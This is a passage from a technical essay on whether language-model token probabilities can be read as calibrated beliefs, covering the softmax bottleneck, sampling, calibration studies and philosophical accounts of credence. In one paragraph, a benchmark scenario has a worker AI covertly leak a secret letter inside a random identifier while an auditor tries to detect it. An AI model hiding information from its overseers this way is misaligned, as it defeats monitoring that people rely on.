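Whether this matters for real language depends on the rank of A, which nobody can measure directly because the true probabilities are unknown. Yang and colleagues hypothesize that it is high because continuations depend on context in subtle ways. For example, "korea" is a likely word after "north" in a news article on international politics but not in a textbook on US domestic history. A low rank would also mean that a few hundred basic patterns generate every distribution in the language, and Yang and colleagues know of nothing in linguistics or cognitive science that corresponds to them.

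Their experimental evidence comes from a mixture of softmaxes, which averages the probabilities from several softmaxes, each with its own hidden state. The logarithm of an average is not linear in the hidden states, so the rank limit no longer applies. On Penn Treebank, a small text dataset, the mixture lowered a recurrent network's perplexity from 57.3 to 54.4 with slightly fewer parameters. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the gain is about 0.05 nats per word. But a mixture differs from a single softmax in more than its rank, and *On the SoftMax Bottleneck of Recurrent Language Models* disputes, based on many experiments, that higher rank is closely correlated with better performance.

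The theorem shows that there is an error but not how large it is. In *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023) use a standard result on low-rank approximation to calculate a minimum. The smallest possible total squared error in the log-probabilities is the sum of the squared singular values of A from the (D + 2)th on. Singular values measure how much each successive pattern contributes to a matrix, so this minimum is small if the contributions fall off quickly. Whether they do is an empirical question about text.

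That total also counts all tokens equally, whereas training gives more weight to errors on likely tokens. A model that gives a token half its true probability makes an error of 0.69 in log-probability, whether the true probability is 0.5 or one millionth. If the other tokens keep their proportions, this error raises the expected loss by 0.14 nats in the first case and by less than a millionth of a nat in the second. Training should therefore lead a model with too few dimensions to use them on the likely tokens and leave the errors on the unlikely ones.

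*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure* (2025) complicates the idea that the output layer makes these matrices low-rank. It replaces the single next token with whole continuations, so that each entry of the matrix is the log-probability of a continuation given a prompt. The output layer limits the rank only for continuations of one token. For longer continuations, the network computes a new hidden state at each step, and nothing in the last layer forces the larger matrix to have low rank. The paper nevertheless reports approximately the same low-dimensional structure, so at least some of it must come from what the models learned or from the layers below. This finding is about models, and the true distribution of language could still be more complicated.

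### Words that cannot take the lead

The middle token on the line could never come first because its weight lay between the other two. The same thing can happen in any number of dimensions. The convex hull of a set of points is the smallest convex shape that contains them. If a token's vector lies inside the hull of the other tokens' vectors, it is a weighted average of some of them. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, so it can't exceed the largest of them. The LessWrong forum post *explaining solidgoldmagikarp by looking at it from random* uses this argument to explain why GPT models seemed unable to produce certain odd strings, and conjectures that the tokens for those strings lie inside the hull.

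A linear program can test whether any hidden state would rank a given token first. *a mechanistic explanation for solidgoldmagikarp like tokens* describes such a test on GPT-2 small. Some of the suspicious tokens were only hard to produce, while others could never rank first. For token 30208, the solver found no direction that put it ahead by even about a ten-millionth, and " exting" always scored very slightly higher. In 2022, researchers searched 7 language models and 143 translation models for tokens that could never rank first. They found them in only 13 models, all of them translation models, and the affected tokens were all noisy and infrequent.

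A short calculation suggests why tokens that can never be the most probable are so rare. Suppose each token's vector consists of D independent random numbers with variance 1. If the hidden state equals one token's vector, that token has a logit of about D, while the largest of the other logits is about √(2D ln V), where V is the vocabulary size. For D = 1,000 and V = 100,000, these are 1,000 and 152, so that token is easily the most probable. The exceptions are likely to be tokens whose vectors are unusually short and lie near the middle of the others.

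Tokens that should share the lead are a more serious problem, because they are not rare or meaningless. *Revisiting the Architectures like Pointer Networks to Efficiently Improve the Next Word* (2023) gives the example of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman", whose vectors tend to form a parallelogram. If the parallelogram is exact, the logits of "king" and "woman" have the same sum as those of "queen" and "man", and therefore

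p(king) · p(woman) = p(queen) · p(man)

Suppose that a story has introduced a king and a woman, and the next word should be "king" or "woman" with equal probability. If each gets probability x, then the probabilities of "queen" and "man" multiply to x², so they must add up to at least 2x. The four probabilities can't add up to more than 1, so x is at most 0.25, and at least half of the probability goes to words that don't belong. A user would think the model was uncertain among four words, although the context leaves only two.

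Chang and McCallum generalized this example in 2022 and found that GPT-2 often failed to rank the right candidates first in ambiguous contexts. This is the most worrying evidence for distortion, because it concerns likely tokens. But real word vectors form only rough parallelograms, which leaves a model some room to separate the right pair from the wrong one.

### Truncation and the tail

Errors on unlikely tokens matter mainly because there are so many such tokens. If 50,000 tokens that make no sense in a context each get a probability of one in a million, their combined probability is 5%. A program that samples from the full distribution would then pick about ten of them in a text of 200 tokens. Developers usually avoid this with truncation sampling, which removes the unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling keeps the smallest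 set of top tokens whose total probability reaches a chosen level.

Finlayson and colleagues explain why a threshold works. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than δ. If some token has a true probability of zero, the others have a true total of 1, and the model must give them at least e^(−δ) in total. This leaves at most 1 − e^(−δ) for the impossible token, so a threshold at that value removes every impossible token.

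The guarantee is weak in practice. A δ of 0.01 requires a threshold of about 1%, and a δ of 0.1 requires 9.5%, which would also remove many sensible words. Finlayson and colleagues give a general upper bound for δ, which is minus the logarithm of the smallest predicted probability. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, this bound is at least 11.5 nats, which would put the threshold above 99.99%. Their result therefore explains why removing the tail helps, but not where the tail begins. It also holds whatever causes the underestimates, so the success of truncation is not specific evidence that the output layer distorts the probabilities. Finlayson and colleagues expect that there are many causes.

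Their second result does depend on the output layer. Let q be the model's distribution and p the true one. At the hidden state with the lowest loss in a given context, the slope of the loss is zero in every direction, which requires

Wᵀq = Wᵀp

The average token vector must be the same under both distributions. This gives D equations for V unknown probabilities, which means many possible true distributions fit the same output.

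For the three tokens on a line, the only equation fixes the difference between the probabilities of the outer two. If the model outputs 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, that difference is 0.575. The true probability of the first token could be anything from 0.575 to 0.788, and that of the middle token anything from 0 to 0.425. Even with the best possible training, a user who reads 0.665 knows the true value only to within about 0.1 in either direction.

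Finlayson and colleagues turn this into a sampling method that keeps a token only if every distribution that fits the equations gives it some probability. On the line, it would keep the first token and drop the other two. Unlike a threshold, it can drop a token and still keep a less probable one. After the prompt "Taylor", a version that also uses a threshold-style constraint dropped some implausible tokens that had a high probability under GPT-2 XL and kept many plausible but less probable ones. In pilot tests on open-ended text, it beat threshold methods at settings close to greedy decoding, in both automatic and human evaluations. This suggests that GPT-2 XL's output layer puts some tokens in the wrong order, and that the errors are not confined to the far tail.

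### How many tokens fit at the top

Two dimensions are enough for one top token. Zucchet and colleagues work out exactly how many a model needs for k equally likely tokens and no others. If the token vectors are arranged in the best possible way, a hidden size of 2k is enough for any k tokens.

A single token can have the highest probability if it is a corner of the hull, and two can tie for the highest if an edge joins them. On the clock face, edges join only neighbors, so twelve and six can't tie for the highest. But in four dimensions, any number of points can be arranged so that an edge joins every pair.

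One such arrangement gives token number t the vector (t, t², t³, t⁴). To make tokens 3 and 8 share the lead, take the polynomial

−(t − 3)²(t − 8)²

and multiply it out. The coefficients of t, t², t³ and t⁴ are the hidden state, and the constant term drops out because the softmax ignores it. The polynomial is 0 for tokens 3 and 8, −16 for tokens 4 and 7, and −36 or lower for all the others. Tokens 3 and 8 therefore get 0.5 each to within a ten-millionth, even in a vocabulary of 100,000. For k tokens the polynomial has degree 2k, which is where the 2k dimensions come from.

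By this count, a model with a hidden size of 4,096 could spread its probability evenly over any 2,048 tokens. But no real model has such weights. Even in the four-dimensional example, the last coordinate of token 100,000 would be 10²⁰, and ordinary rounding would erase the small differences the construction depends on. Even though suitable weights provably exist, training may not find them. This is Godey and Artzi's main concern, because the output layer compresses the error signal on its way back to the rest of the network.

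Basri and Jacobs (2026) prove in *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most* that even a random output matrix, with no special arrangement, can produce accurate probabilities for the top m tokens, for rather large values of m. Their experiments on random and trained matrices support this result. They also derive limits on how many probabilities any trained matrix can specify.

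The proof uses a hidden state that gives all m chosen tokens a logit of exactly 1. When m is below D, there are many such states, and the shortest one has an explicit formula. The main step is to show that all other tokens probably get logits below 1. Multiplying the hidden state by a large number then widens the gap until the chosen tokens have nearly all the probability. Giving the chosen tokens unequal probabilities requires only a small addition that sets the differences among their logits.

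A rough calculation gives a sense of scale. If the weights are again random with variance 1, the squared length of the shortest state is about m/(D − m), and the largest of the other logits is about that length times √(2 ln V). This stays below 1 as long as

m < D / (1 + 2 ln V)

Godey and Artzi's training experiments use a hidden size of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 49,152, which gives a limit of about 180 tokens. This is far below 2,048 but far above the number of plausible answers to most factual questions. Using a different approach, Zucchet and colleagues similarly find that, for random weights, the required hidden size remains proportional to k, with an extra factor that grows like the logarithm of V/k.

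Some contexts in ordinary text come close to this limit. Godey and Artzi measured the entropy of Llama-3.1-8B's predictions on web pages and found a non-negligible number of contexts with values above 5. If the unit is the nat, an entropy of 5 corresponds to about 150 equally likely tokens. The limit is a rough estimate for random weights, and trained weights may do better or worse.

The proof also uses a hidden state that may be hard for real layers to compute, since the formula inverts a different matrix for each set of tokens. A toy experiment suggests that a network can learn an easier method. A researcher trained a tiny network, with one hidden layer much smaller than its vocabulary, to spread probability evenly over a given set of tokens. The network appeared to learn something close to a Bloom filter, a compact way to store a set that recognizes every member but sometimes accepts non-members.

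Each token had its own code, a small subset of the available positions. The network marked every position that belonged to at least one chosen token, and a token's logit depended on how many of its positions were marked. Suppose the chosen tokens are "mat", with positions 1 and 4, and "floor", with positions 2 and 5. The network then marks positions 1, 2, 4 and 5. If "seven" has positions 1 and 5, both are marked, so it gets the same logit as the two correct words. A token with only one marked position gets a lower logit. The logits therefore take only a few distinct values.

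If each token has 20 positions and half of all positions are marked, a token outside the set has all 20 of its positions marked about once in a million cases. With a vocabulary of 100,000, about one context in ten would have such a false member. Its high probability would be a clear architectural artifact, because it would result from an accidental overlap of codes. This is only a toy result, and there is no evidence that large language models use codes of this kind.

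### Which probabilities are at risk

The theorem matters much more for entropy over the whole vocabulary than for the probability of the top token. If only one token is possible in a context, but the model gives it a probability of 0.95 and gives a millionth each to 50,000 others, the top probability is wrong by 0.05. The entropy should be zero but is 0.74 nats, slightly more than that of a fair coin, and nearly all of it comes from the 50,000 other tokens. An entropy computed from only the 20 most likely tokens leaves out nearly all of these, so it may be closer to the truth than the full entropy, although Toney-Wails and Wails regard it as slightly too low.

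Zucchet and colleagues observed errors of this kind in a setting where they knew the true distribution. They used word statistics from a collection of simple children's stories to build artificial text in which the two previous words fully determine the probabilities of the next word. They then trained a transformer with 4 million parameters on this text. Among contexts that were equally common in training, the model fitted the more ambiguous ones worse. It consistently gave some probability to words that never followed, so its entropy was too high.

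They then changed one component at a time, which is necessary to attribute an error to the output layer. A larger hidden size reduced errors considerably in ambiguous contexts but made almost no difference where only one word could follow. Increasing the model's overall size helped about equally in both cases. But training on the full true distribution instead of single sampled words also helped mainly in ambiguous contexts, so training noise produces some of the same errors as a narrow output layer.

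The same pattern appeared in a comparison of OLMo-2 1B with OLMo-2 13B on natural text, which used the larger model in place of the unknown true distribution. This is weaker evidence because the larger model has the same kind of output layer and may share some of the errors.

Short factual answers are among the least affected by the softmax bottleneck. To answer a multiple-choice question with four lettered options, a model only has to assign the right probabilities to four tokens. A hidden size of 8 would be enough with suitable weights, and real models have hundreds of times as many dimensions. The bottleneck is therefore a poor explanation when a model gives a probability of 0.95 to the wrong letter.

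## The view that token probabilities answer a different question

On the third view, token probabilities can be the wrong numbers for a user even if the model matches its training text exactly and its output layer distorts nothing. The user wants to know how likely an answer is to be right, or how likely an event is, and the probability of the next words can differ from both.

### Three distributions for one die

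For the prompt "Maya rolled a die that lands on six half of the time and on each other face one time in ten. It came up", at least three distributions over the next word could be considered correct. Wagner and Abend (2025) distinguish them using the example of a biased coin in *Express Your Doubts*, a position paper for the 2026 machine learning conference ICML.

The completion distribution is how often texts that begin with the prompt continue with each number. Writers often mention a loaded die because it is about to land on six, so sixes are probably more common in such texts than in real rolls. The response distribution describes how a trained assistant should answer when a user wants its best guess. The event distribution is how often the die lands on each face.

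| Outcome | Completion (invented) | Response | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six | 0.70 | 1 | 0.50 |
| One | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Each of two to five | 0.05 | 0 | 0.10 |

Suppose a die lands on six 50% of the time and on each other face 10% of the time. An assistant that always guesses six is right 50% of the time, while one whose guesses match this event distribution is right only 0.5² + 5 × 0.1² = 30% of the time. Log loss reverses the ranking. The event distribution has an expected loss of 1.50 nats, while assigning six a probability of 1 gives an infinite expected loss, because the other faces sometimes come up.

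If the user instead asks for the probability of a six, the best response is "50%", and the model should put nearly all its probability on those tokens. Wagner and Abend call this second-order prediction. The user reads the probability in the answer and can ignore the token probabilities.

### The case against logprobs as event probabilities

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants event probabilities should ask for them through second-order prediction and not use logprobs. The abstract of *Position: Express Your Doubts* on the ICML site calls this "the only theoretically sound method". The May 2026 version is milder, calling the method sound and making an exception for dedicated training of a separate probability estimator.

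The argument starts from the fact that pretraining text does not record events faithfully. Wagner and Abend cite earlier work in which language models tended to describe bananas as green, presumably because people rarely mention the color of yellow ones. The frequency of a completion in text matches the frequency of the event only if writers observe the outcomes and always report them.

For many factual questions, however, this condition roughly holds. Quiz writers look up the answers and print them whatever they are. A model that can't predict the next line of a quiz is therefore mostly uncertain about the fact, so an accurate probability for that line is also a reasonable probability that the answer is right. This would explain why Kadavath and colleagues, and later Nakkiran and colleagues, found base models well calibrated on questions. The argument doesn't apply to bananas, or to anything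 else that writers mention selectively.

Sincere writers can also be wrong. In a 2022 survey of American adults, about 10% said that the Earth is flat and another 10% were unsure. A model that copied these shares would tell one user in ten that the Earth is flat, and 10% is far too high a probability for that claim. Opinion shares can also be too low. If 101 people judge a question independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 98% of the time, even though its share is usually near 60%. A defender of logprobs can answer that every probability depends on its context, and that a prompt resembling an astronomy exam will shift the probabilities toward what well-informed writers would say. That works for the shape of the Earth, but on a disputed question the user would first have to know which writers are well informed.

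Post-training then changes the target from completions to responses. Reinforcement learning rewards single outputs, so a model maximizes its expected reward by always giving the best one. Even ordinary training with the log loss can teach a model to do this if the example answers are best guesses. Wagner and Abend illustrate the difference with "The keys to the cabinet". A model that continues this text should give "are" a probability equal to how often it follows these words, but a model asked which word is *most likely* to follow should answer "are" almost every time, if that is the most common continuation.

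Training usually doesn't move all the probability to the single best answer, because developers add a penalty for departing from the pretraining distribution, as Wagner and Abend acknowledge. With the usual penalty, the best trade-off multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, where r is the answer's expected reward and β is the strength of the penalty. If a model starts with the true distribution for Maya's die and gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess, the expected reward is 0.5 for six and 0.1 for any other face. With β = 1, the probability of six rises only from 0.50 to 0.60, but with β = 0.1 it rises to 0.98. Someone who knew r and β could work backward to the original 0.50, but users know neither value.

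Wagner and Abend use this account to reinterpret the finding that models are overconfident. Suppose one model answers a question about an economist's birthday with a date, and another gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. If that date is the best guess available to each, both should give it every time. A high probability of generating the date therefore doesn't show that either model is confident. On this reading, much of the overconfidence reported in the literature reflects a category error, since researchers compared two distributions that were never supposed to match. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLMs is Just Unsupervised Clustering* (2026), another ICML position paper, similarly argues that most current uncertainty methods measure how consistent a model's answers are with each other, not whether they are correct.

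The results for base models are a problem for this part of the argument. Wagner and Abend list the study by Kadavath and colleagues among those that generally found poor calibration, although its largest models were well calibrated. Wagner and Abend also expect a prompt with a few solved examples to produce a response distribution. Nakkiran and colleagues used five solved examples in every prompt, and their base models still gave different answers about as often as calibration requires. Asking a model a question is therefore not enough to make it concentrate probability on its best guess. Post-training may have that effect, but the overconfidence of post-trained models is weak evidence for this explanation because other explanations predict it too.

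The last step in the argument is the claim that second-order prediction faces no comparable obstacle. When the goal is accuracy, an assistant has no reason to report anything other than its actual probability estimate, and ordinary post-training can improve such reports. However, a stated "70%" is also text, and models learn to produce it partly from people who state probabilities badly. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but cite a comparison in which they did better than logprobs. They attribute the remaining errors to limits in the model's knowledge or reasoning, not to the method.

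*ProbabilityBench* (Dai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of these errors in three simulated worlds whose rules determine the exact probability of each event. In one, a worker AI leaks a secret letter half of the time by writing it at a fixed position in an otherwise random identifier. Suppose an auditor knows only that the secret is one of four letters, and sees one of those four at that position. That particular letter would appear there with probability 1/4 if the worker had leaked the secret and 1/26 if not, so the probability of a leak is 26/30, or 0.867.

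Sixteen models read descriptions of such cases, along with 25 examples with known outcomes, and reported probabilities. Eight were general generative models and eight were decision models, which are built for this kind of task. Decision models produced ten of the 14 results with the best combinations of cost and accuracy, which fits Wagner and Abend's exception for dedicated estimators. In a separate test that varied the number of examples, GPT-5.6 Luna's average error in a world about peer review rose from 0.199 nats with no examples to 0.411 with 50. A forecaster who gives 79% to an event with even odds has an error of about 0.2 nats, and one who gives it 87% has an error of about 0.4. These results show that asking a model for probabilities does not guarantee good ones. The benchmark did not compare the reported probabilities with logprobs, so it does not show which method is better.

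### Ten games of chance

Toney-Wails and Wails tested the opposite case, in which the event probabilities are common knowledge, to see whether the token probabilities match them. They gave GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-Chat ten prompts, such as "Flip a coin" and "Pick a Shakespeare play". A second version of each prompt added a word or phrase such as "fair" or "uniformly at random". All the prompts told the model to respond only with the result. They collected five responses to each version from each model and averaged the probabilities of the answers.

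Every response was valid. Neither model rolled a seven or invented a play, although DeepSeek sometimes left out part of an answer, such as the color of a roulette pocket. The probabilities were much too high, even in the second version:

| Task | Theoretical | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.500 | 0.999 | 0.998 |
| Rock, paper, scissors | 0.333 | 0.5 | 0.978 |
| Die roll | 0.167 | 0.924 | 0.593 |
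| Roulette | 0.026 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| Playing card | 0.019 | 0.13 | 0.994 |
| Bingo ball | 0.013 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Month and day | 0.003 | 0.028 | 0.6 |

In all ten tasks, the entropy of both models' answers was off by more than 30%. Asking for randomness helped in some cases and hurt in others. GPT-4.1's probability for its chosen Shakespeare play fell from 0.66 to 0.20, but DeepSeek's probability for its chosen playing card, usually the seven of hearts, rose from 0.6 to 0.994.

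The 0.999 for "Heads" may be an excellent prediction of what GPT-4.1 will write, since all ten of its coin flips came up heads. Both models could describe the correct distributions in conversation, so the 0.999 is not an estimate of how the coin will land.

Each of those answers is fine by itself, and the fault appears only across many of them. This fits Wagner and Abend's account, because rewarding single outputs does not train a model to vary them. But users misreading the numbers cannot explain the whole mismatch, because someone who asks for a fair coin flip wants the responses to follow the event distribution, and these models' responses did not.

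The experiment can't identify the cause. Both models had gone through post-training, and without a base model for comparison, a bias toward "Heads" in the training text is as good an explanation as the reward. One DeepSeek result also looks odd. When the prompt didn't mention fairness, the model rolled a 4 all five times, at a mean reported probability of 0.3. Independent draws at those probabilities would produce five 4s at most about once in 400 attempts, so the logprobs the service reported may not be the ones it used to pick the tokens.

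### A fair coin and an unknown coin

Even a correct event probability can leave out information the user needs. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, asked a Llama 2 model to name a president. The most likely first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, because many names would have been right. The model was much more confident when answering a question about the future of the universe, which physicists have not settled. Adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer doesn't fix this, since Barack Obama and Abraham Lincoln are different correct answers.

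*Experts Don't Cheat* (Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a low probability with two possible explanations. A model asked about digit 5641 of π might give "That is 7" a low probability because it doesn't know the digit, or because there are many other good replies, such as "Sure, it's an odd number". The low probability alone doesn't show whether the model knows the digit.

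A predictive distribution is an average, so it can't separate randomness in an outcome from uncertainty about that outcome's probability. Let θ be a coin's true chance of landing heads. Suppose one model assigns probability 1 to θ = 0.5, while another assigns probability 1/2 each to θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.1. The second model's probability for heads is (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5, the same as the first's. The expected log loss on a single flip depends only on this average, so training on single flips doesn't reward distinguishing the two cases.

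The two cases differ on a second flip of the same coin. After one head, the probability of another stays at 0.5 for the fair coin but rises to 0.82 for the unknown coin, because the first flip gives the model information it lacked about that coin. The 0.82 is the probability of two heads in a row, (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, divided by the probability of one head, 0.5.

Johnson and colleagues turn this into a training method. The model learns from two independent answers to each question, and may look at the first while it predicts the second. If p(y) is the probability of answer y, and p(y | y) is its probability after the model has seen y as the first answer, then

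variance of the true probability = p(y) · [p(y | y) − p(y)]

For the unknown coin this is 0.5 × 0.32 = 0.16, the variance of a θ that lies 0.4 above or below its mean, and for the fair coin it is zero. The formula requires the model to be calibrated on pairs of answers. In tests on ambiguous images, artificial language and a navigation task, the method was more accurate than existing techniques at estimating what the models didn't know.

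Most datasets have only one answer per question. *Do you understand epistemic uncertainty?* (2025) proves that a model can estimate its total uncertainty from such data but cannot divide it into aleatoric and epistemic parts without assumptions about where the data come from. The standard Bayesian division needs a distribution over the model's parameters. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that large language models have too many parameters for this, and that the parameters are often inaccessible.

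The confusion has practical effects. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) reports that Gemma-3-12b's correct answers had higher uncertainty scores when a question had several right answers, which made them harder to tell from wrong answers. On underspecified questions, the model tended to settle on one interpretation, and its uncertainty was lower than for wrong answers. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues found in *The Illusion of Certainty* (2025) that uncertainty estimators that work well on unambiguous questions fall almost to chance on ambiguous ones. Poor model fit in ambiguous contexts could explain part of this, but even a perfect fit would leave the two kinds of uncertainty mixed.

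### Looking for evidence in the raw logits

Some of the missing information might be present inside the model but lost in its output. Liang and colleagues rank hidden states as carrying the most information, followed by token probabilities and then meanings. In their example, a small Qwen model gave the same wrong answer to a math question in repeated samples, while its hidden state lay near a direction associated with uncertainty.

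The softmax removes information about the constant shared by all the logits. "Heads" and "tails" get 0.5 each whether both logits are 2 or 12. Ma and colleagues think this lost constant measures how much evidence the model has. In their example, one question appears 3 times in the training data and another appears 3,000 times, and each question's occurrences are split equally among three answers. They expect the second question to have larger logits but the same probabilities.

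Their method, LogTokU, treats the K largest logits as the parameters α₁ to α_K of a Dirichlet distribution. This is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities, and it gets narrower as its parameters grow. Epistemic uncertainty is then

EU = K / Σ (αₖ + 1)

Logits of 20 and 18 give the same softmax probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. With K = 2, however, epistemic uncertainty (EU) is 0.050 for the first pair and 0.033 for the second. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of the probability distributions described by the Dirichlet distribution. High aleatoric uncertainty with low EU should mean that the model has learned several good answers, while high values of both should mean that it hasn't learned any.

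Ma and colleagues combined the two parts into one score and tested it on TruthfulQA with six Llama models. Its AUROC for correct answers ranged from 0.70 to 0.80, compared with 0.64 to 0.73 for token entropy, and it was the best method on every model. In another test, the models labeled the emotion in a tweet and added a second label only when EU was low. With this rule, Llama 2 13B scored 86.2%, compared with 74.9% for a rule based on entropy.

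These results show that the score can be useful, but not that the size of the logits reflects how often the model encountered something in training. There are mathematical reasons to doubt that it does. For each training example, the slope of the log loss with respect to a token's logit is pᵢ − 1 for the correct token and pᵢ for every other token, so the slopes add up to zero. If gradient descent adjusted the logits directly, training on 3,000 flips of a fair coin would leave the sum of the "heads" and "tails" logits unchanged. In a larger vocabulary, the logits of good answers rise while the others fall, but this changes the differences between logits, which the softmax preserves.

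Ma and colleagues accept that adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the loss. They argue that training still controls the scale of the logits, because the loss can be rewritten as an evidence-based term plus terms that restrain them. But the rewritten terms add up to the same loss, so its slope is still zero when all the logits shift equally. The overall level of the logits could depend on training exposure through the weights that contexts share, or other pressures on those weights, but someone would have to measure that.

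The level of the logits is also partly arbitrary. Adding one fixed vector u to every row of the output layer adds u · h to every logit and changes no probability in any context. If this turned logits of 20 and 18 into 10 and 8, EU would double to 0.10 with no change in the model's behavior. EU can therefore pick up an artifact of the output layer, even though it is meant to avoid one from the softmax.

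The Dirichlet step also assumes that logits can be treated as counts. Logits of 20 and 18 then become average probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47, whereas the model's own probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. LogTokU therefore replaces the model's distribution and also estimates how much evidence supports it.

*Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) extends the idea to closed models, whose logits outsiders can't see. It trains a proxy model to reproduce the closed model's responses and computes the evidence from the proxy's logits. This requires the proxy's logits to reflect what the closed model has learned, but the two models may have little in common beyond their outputs.

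A Dirichlet distribution is better grounded when the model learns it from a spread of predictions rather than from observed outcomes alone. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) notes that nobody can observe samples from a distribution over probabilities, so minimizing a loss can't teach a model to predict it faithfully. In *Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025), a student model with a Dirichlet output learns from a teacher's predictive distribution. This output keeps information about how much the teacher's predictions vary, whereas an ordinary softmax output can keep only their average. The student's estimate of epistemic uncertainty depends on how well that variation reflects the teacher's own epistemic uncertainty.

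## Whether a token probability is a degree of belief

Methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty from logits assume that a model can be more or less sure of something. Philosophers call a degree of belief in a proposition a credence. If the 0.95 for "Canberra" is a credence, the model strongly believes that Canberra is Australia's capital. On the first view this reading is roughly right, because the model's token probabilities reflect what it learned about the facts in training. On the third view it is wrong, because the 0.95 is a prediction about words rather than a belief about the world. Calibration can't decide between the two views, because it measures how well the probabilities match outcomes, and they could match whether or not they are credences.

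A credence also seems to differ from a belief about a probability. Someone who is certain that a coin is fair has a credence of 1 in "the chance of heads is 50%" and 0.5 in "the coin will land heads". Some philosophers nevertheless think that credences are thoughts about how probable the evidence makes something. A standard objection is that a person who knows that the evidence points strongly one way, but not which way, may have a middling credence without thinking that the probability is near 50%. Lennertz defends the thesis against this objection in *Are Credences Thoughts about Probability?*. If the thesis is right, a model that writes "70%" may be expressing a credence directly. Otherwise, the written number and the strength of belief are separate and could differ.

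### The Minimal Assent Connection

Token probabilities belong to tokens, and credences belong to propositions. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, connect the two by asking the model "Is it the case that p?" and looking at the probabilities of its possible replies. Let AS be the set of replies that assent, such as "yes", "sure" and "I couldn't agree more", and let DS be the set of replies that dissent, such as "no" and "never". Then

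as(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), over all s in AS

ds(p) = Σ P(s | Is it the case that p?), over all s in DS

cr(p) = as(p) / (as(p) + ds(p))

They call this the Minimal Assent Connection. The division leaves out replies that avoid the question, which would otherwise make every credence too low. The replies in a set must not overlap, or the sum will count some of them twice. For example, the probability of starting a reply with "yes" already includes the probability of "yes, indeed". Hofweber and colleagues also suggest a shortcut that uses only "yes" and "no".

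Suppose p is the proposition that David Fincher directed *Fight Club*. At least two sentences express it, and both fit into the question. With invented probabilities, the result might be:

| Reply | "... that Fincher directed Fight Club?" | "... that Fight Club was directed by Fincher?" |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Other assent | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| "No" | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Other dissent | 0.02 | 0.05 |
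| Anything else | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| cr(p) | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Shortcut | 0.91 | 0.80 |

The gap could change a decision. A bet that wins one point if p is true and loses four if p is false is worth taking only if the credence in p is above 0.8, so the model should accept the bet under one wording and refuse it under the other.

Hofweber and colleagues discuss a similar problem with negation. A model might have a credence of 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p, although the two should add up to 1. They reply that this would make the model less rational but wouldn't show that the numbers aren't credences. They treat the link between a proposition and its negation as at most a norm for rational believers, not as part of what a credence is. This reply is weaker for rewording. A proposition and its negation are two propositions, so the function cr still gives each a definite value, even if the values don't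 add up to 1. With the two *Fight Club* questions, cr gives one proposition two values, and the definition doesn't determine which is the credence.

Their argument that credences should be coherent comes from the philosopher James Joyce. In it, a credence's score is its squared distance from the truth, where a true proposition counts as 1 and a false one as 0. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.9 in p and 0.3 in not-p. Their total score is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 if p is true and 0.81 + 0.49 = 1.30 if p is false. Changing the credences to 0.8 and 0.2, which sum to 1 and so are coherent, lowers the total to 0.08 if p is true and 1.28 if p is false. The coherent pair is therefore closer to the truth in both cases, and Joyce proved that every incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever the facts are.

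This argument applies only to a model that aims at truth, and Hofweber and colleagues think that base models don't. Being false makes a belief defective, but not something merely imagined. The function of a base model's internal states is to predict text, so a false state that predicts text well isn't defective. On this account, even an accurate internal picture of the world isn't a set of beliefs. Fine-tuning that rewards truthful answers can change this, although Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human raters can only reward what they believe to be true.

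This account is hard to combine with the first view because the evidence of calibration is strongest for base models, which on this account have no beliefs. Post-training may give a model beliefs, but it often makes the model's probabilities less calibrated. Someone who wants to call token probabilities credences because base models are calibrated therefore needs a different theory of belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that a system's goal doesn't settle how it reaches that goal. Evolution selected humans for reproductive success, yet humans track the truth in many areas because doing so helps. A text predictor could likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict text. Hofweber and colleagues accept this possibility but deny that the resulting states are beliefs. The disagreement is about whether a belief must have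 truth as its purpose or only has to represent what is true and guide action.

### Three claims about attributing confidence

Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask what researchers mean when they report a model's confidence. They first claim that researchers usually mean it literally. They point out that developers of confidence measures often want honest models, and that some warn that a model could be calibrated merely by imitating a calibrated person. Those developers would have no reason to give this warning if they wanted only calibrated numbers.

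Keeling and Street acknowledge, however, that usage varies. *A decision theorist walks into a seminar*, a satirical blog post by Jessica, describes a speaker who uses "beliefs" in the technical sense of decision theory. The audience objects to the word and to every substitute, until the speaker is left with "pseudo-probability vectors".

Keeling and Street's second claim is that models plausibly have credences, although the evidence is inconclusive. Credences might be the best explanation of abilities such as navigating a simulated space, but so might statistical patterns in language. Researchers can also use a model's hidden states to predict, better than chance, whether a statement is true. This shows that the states contain information about truth, but not that the model represents a proposition together with a degree of confidence in it.

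The third claim is that current methods may fail to measure credences even if models have them. The argument has five steps:

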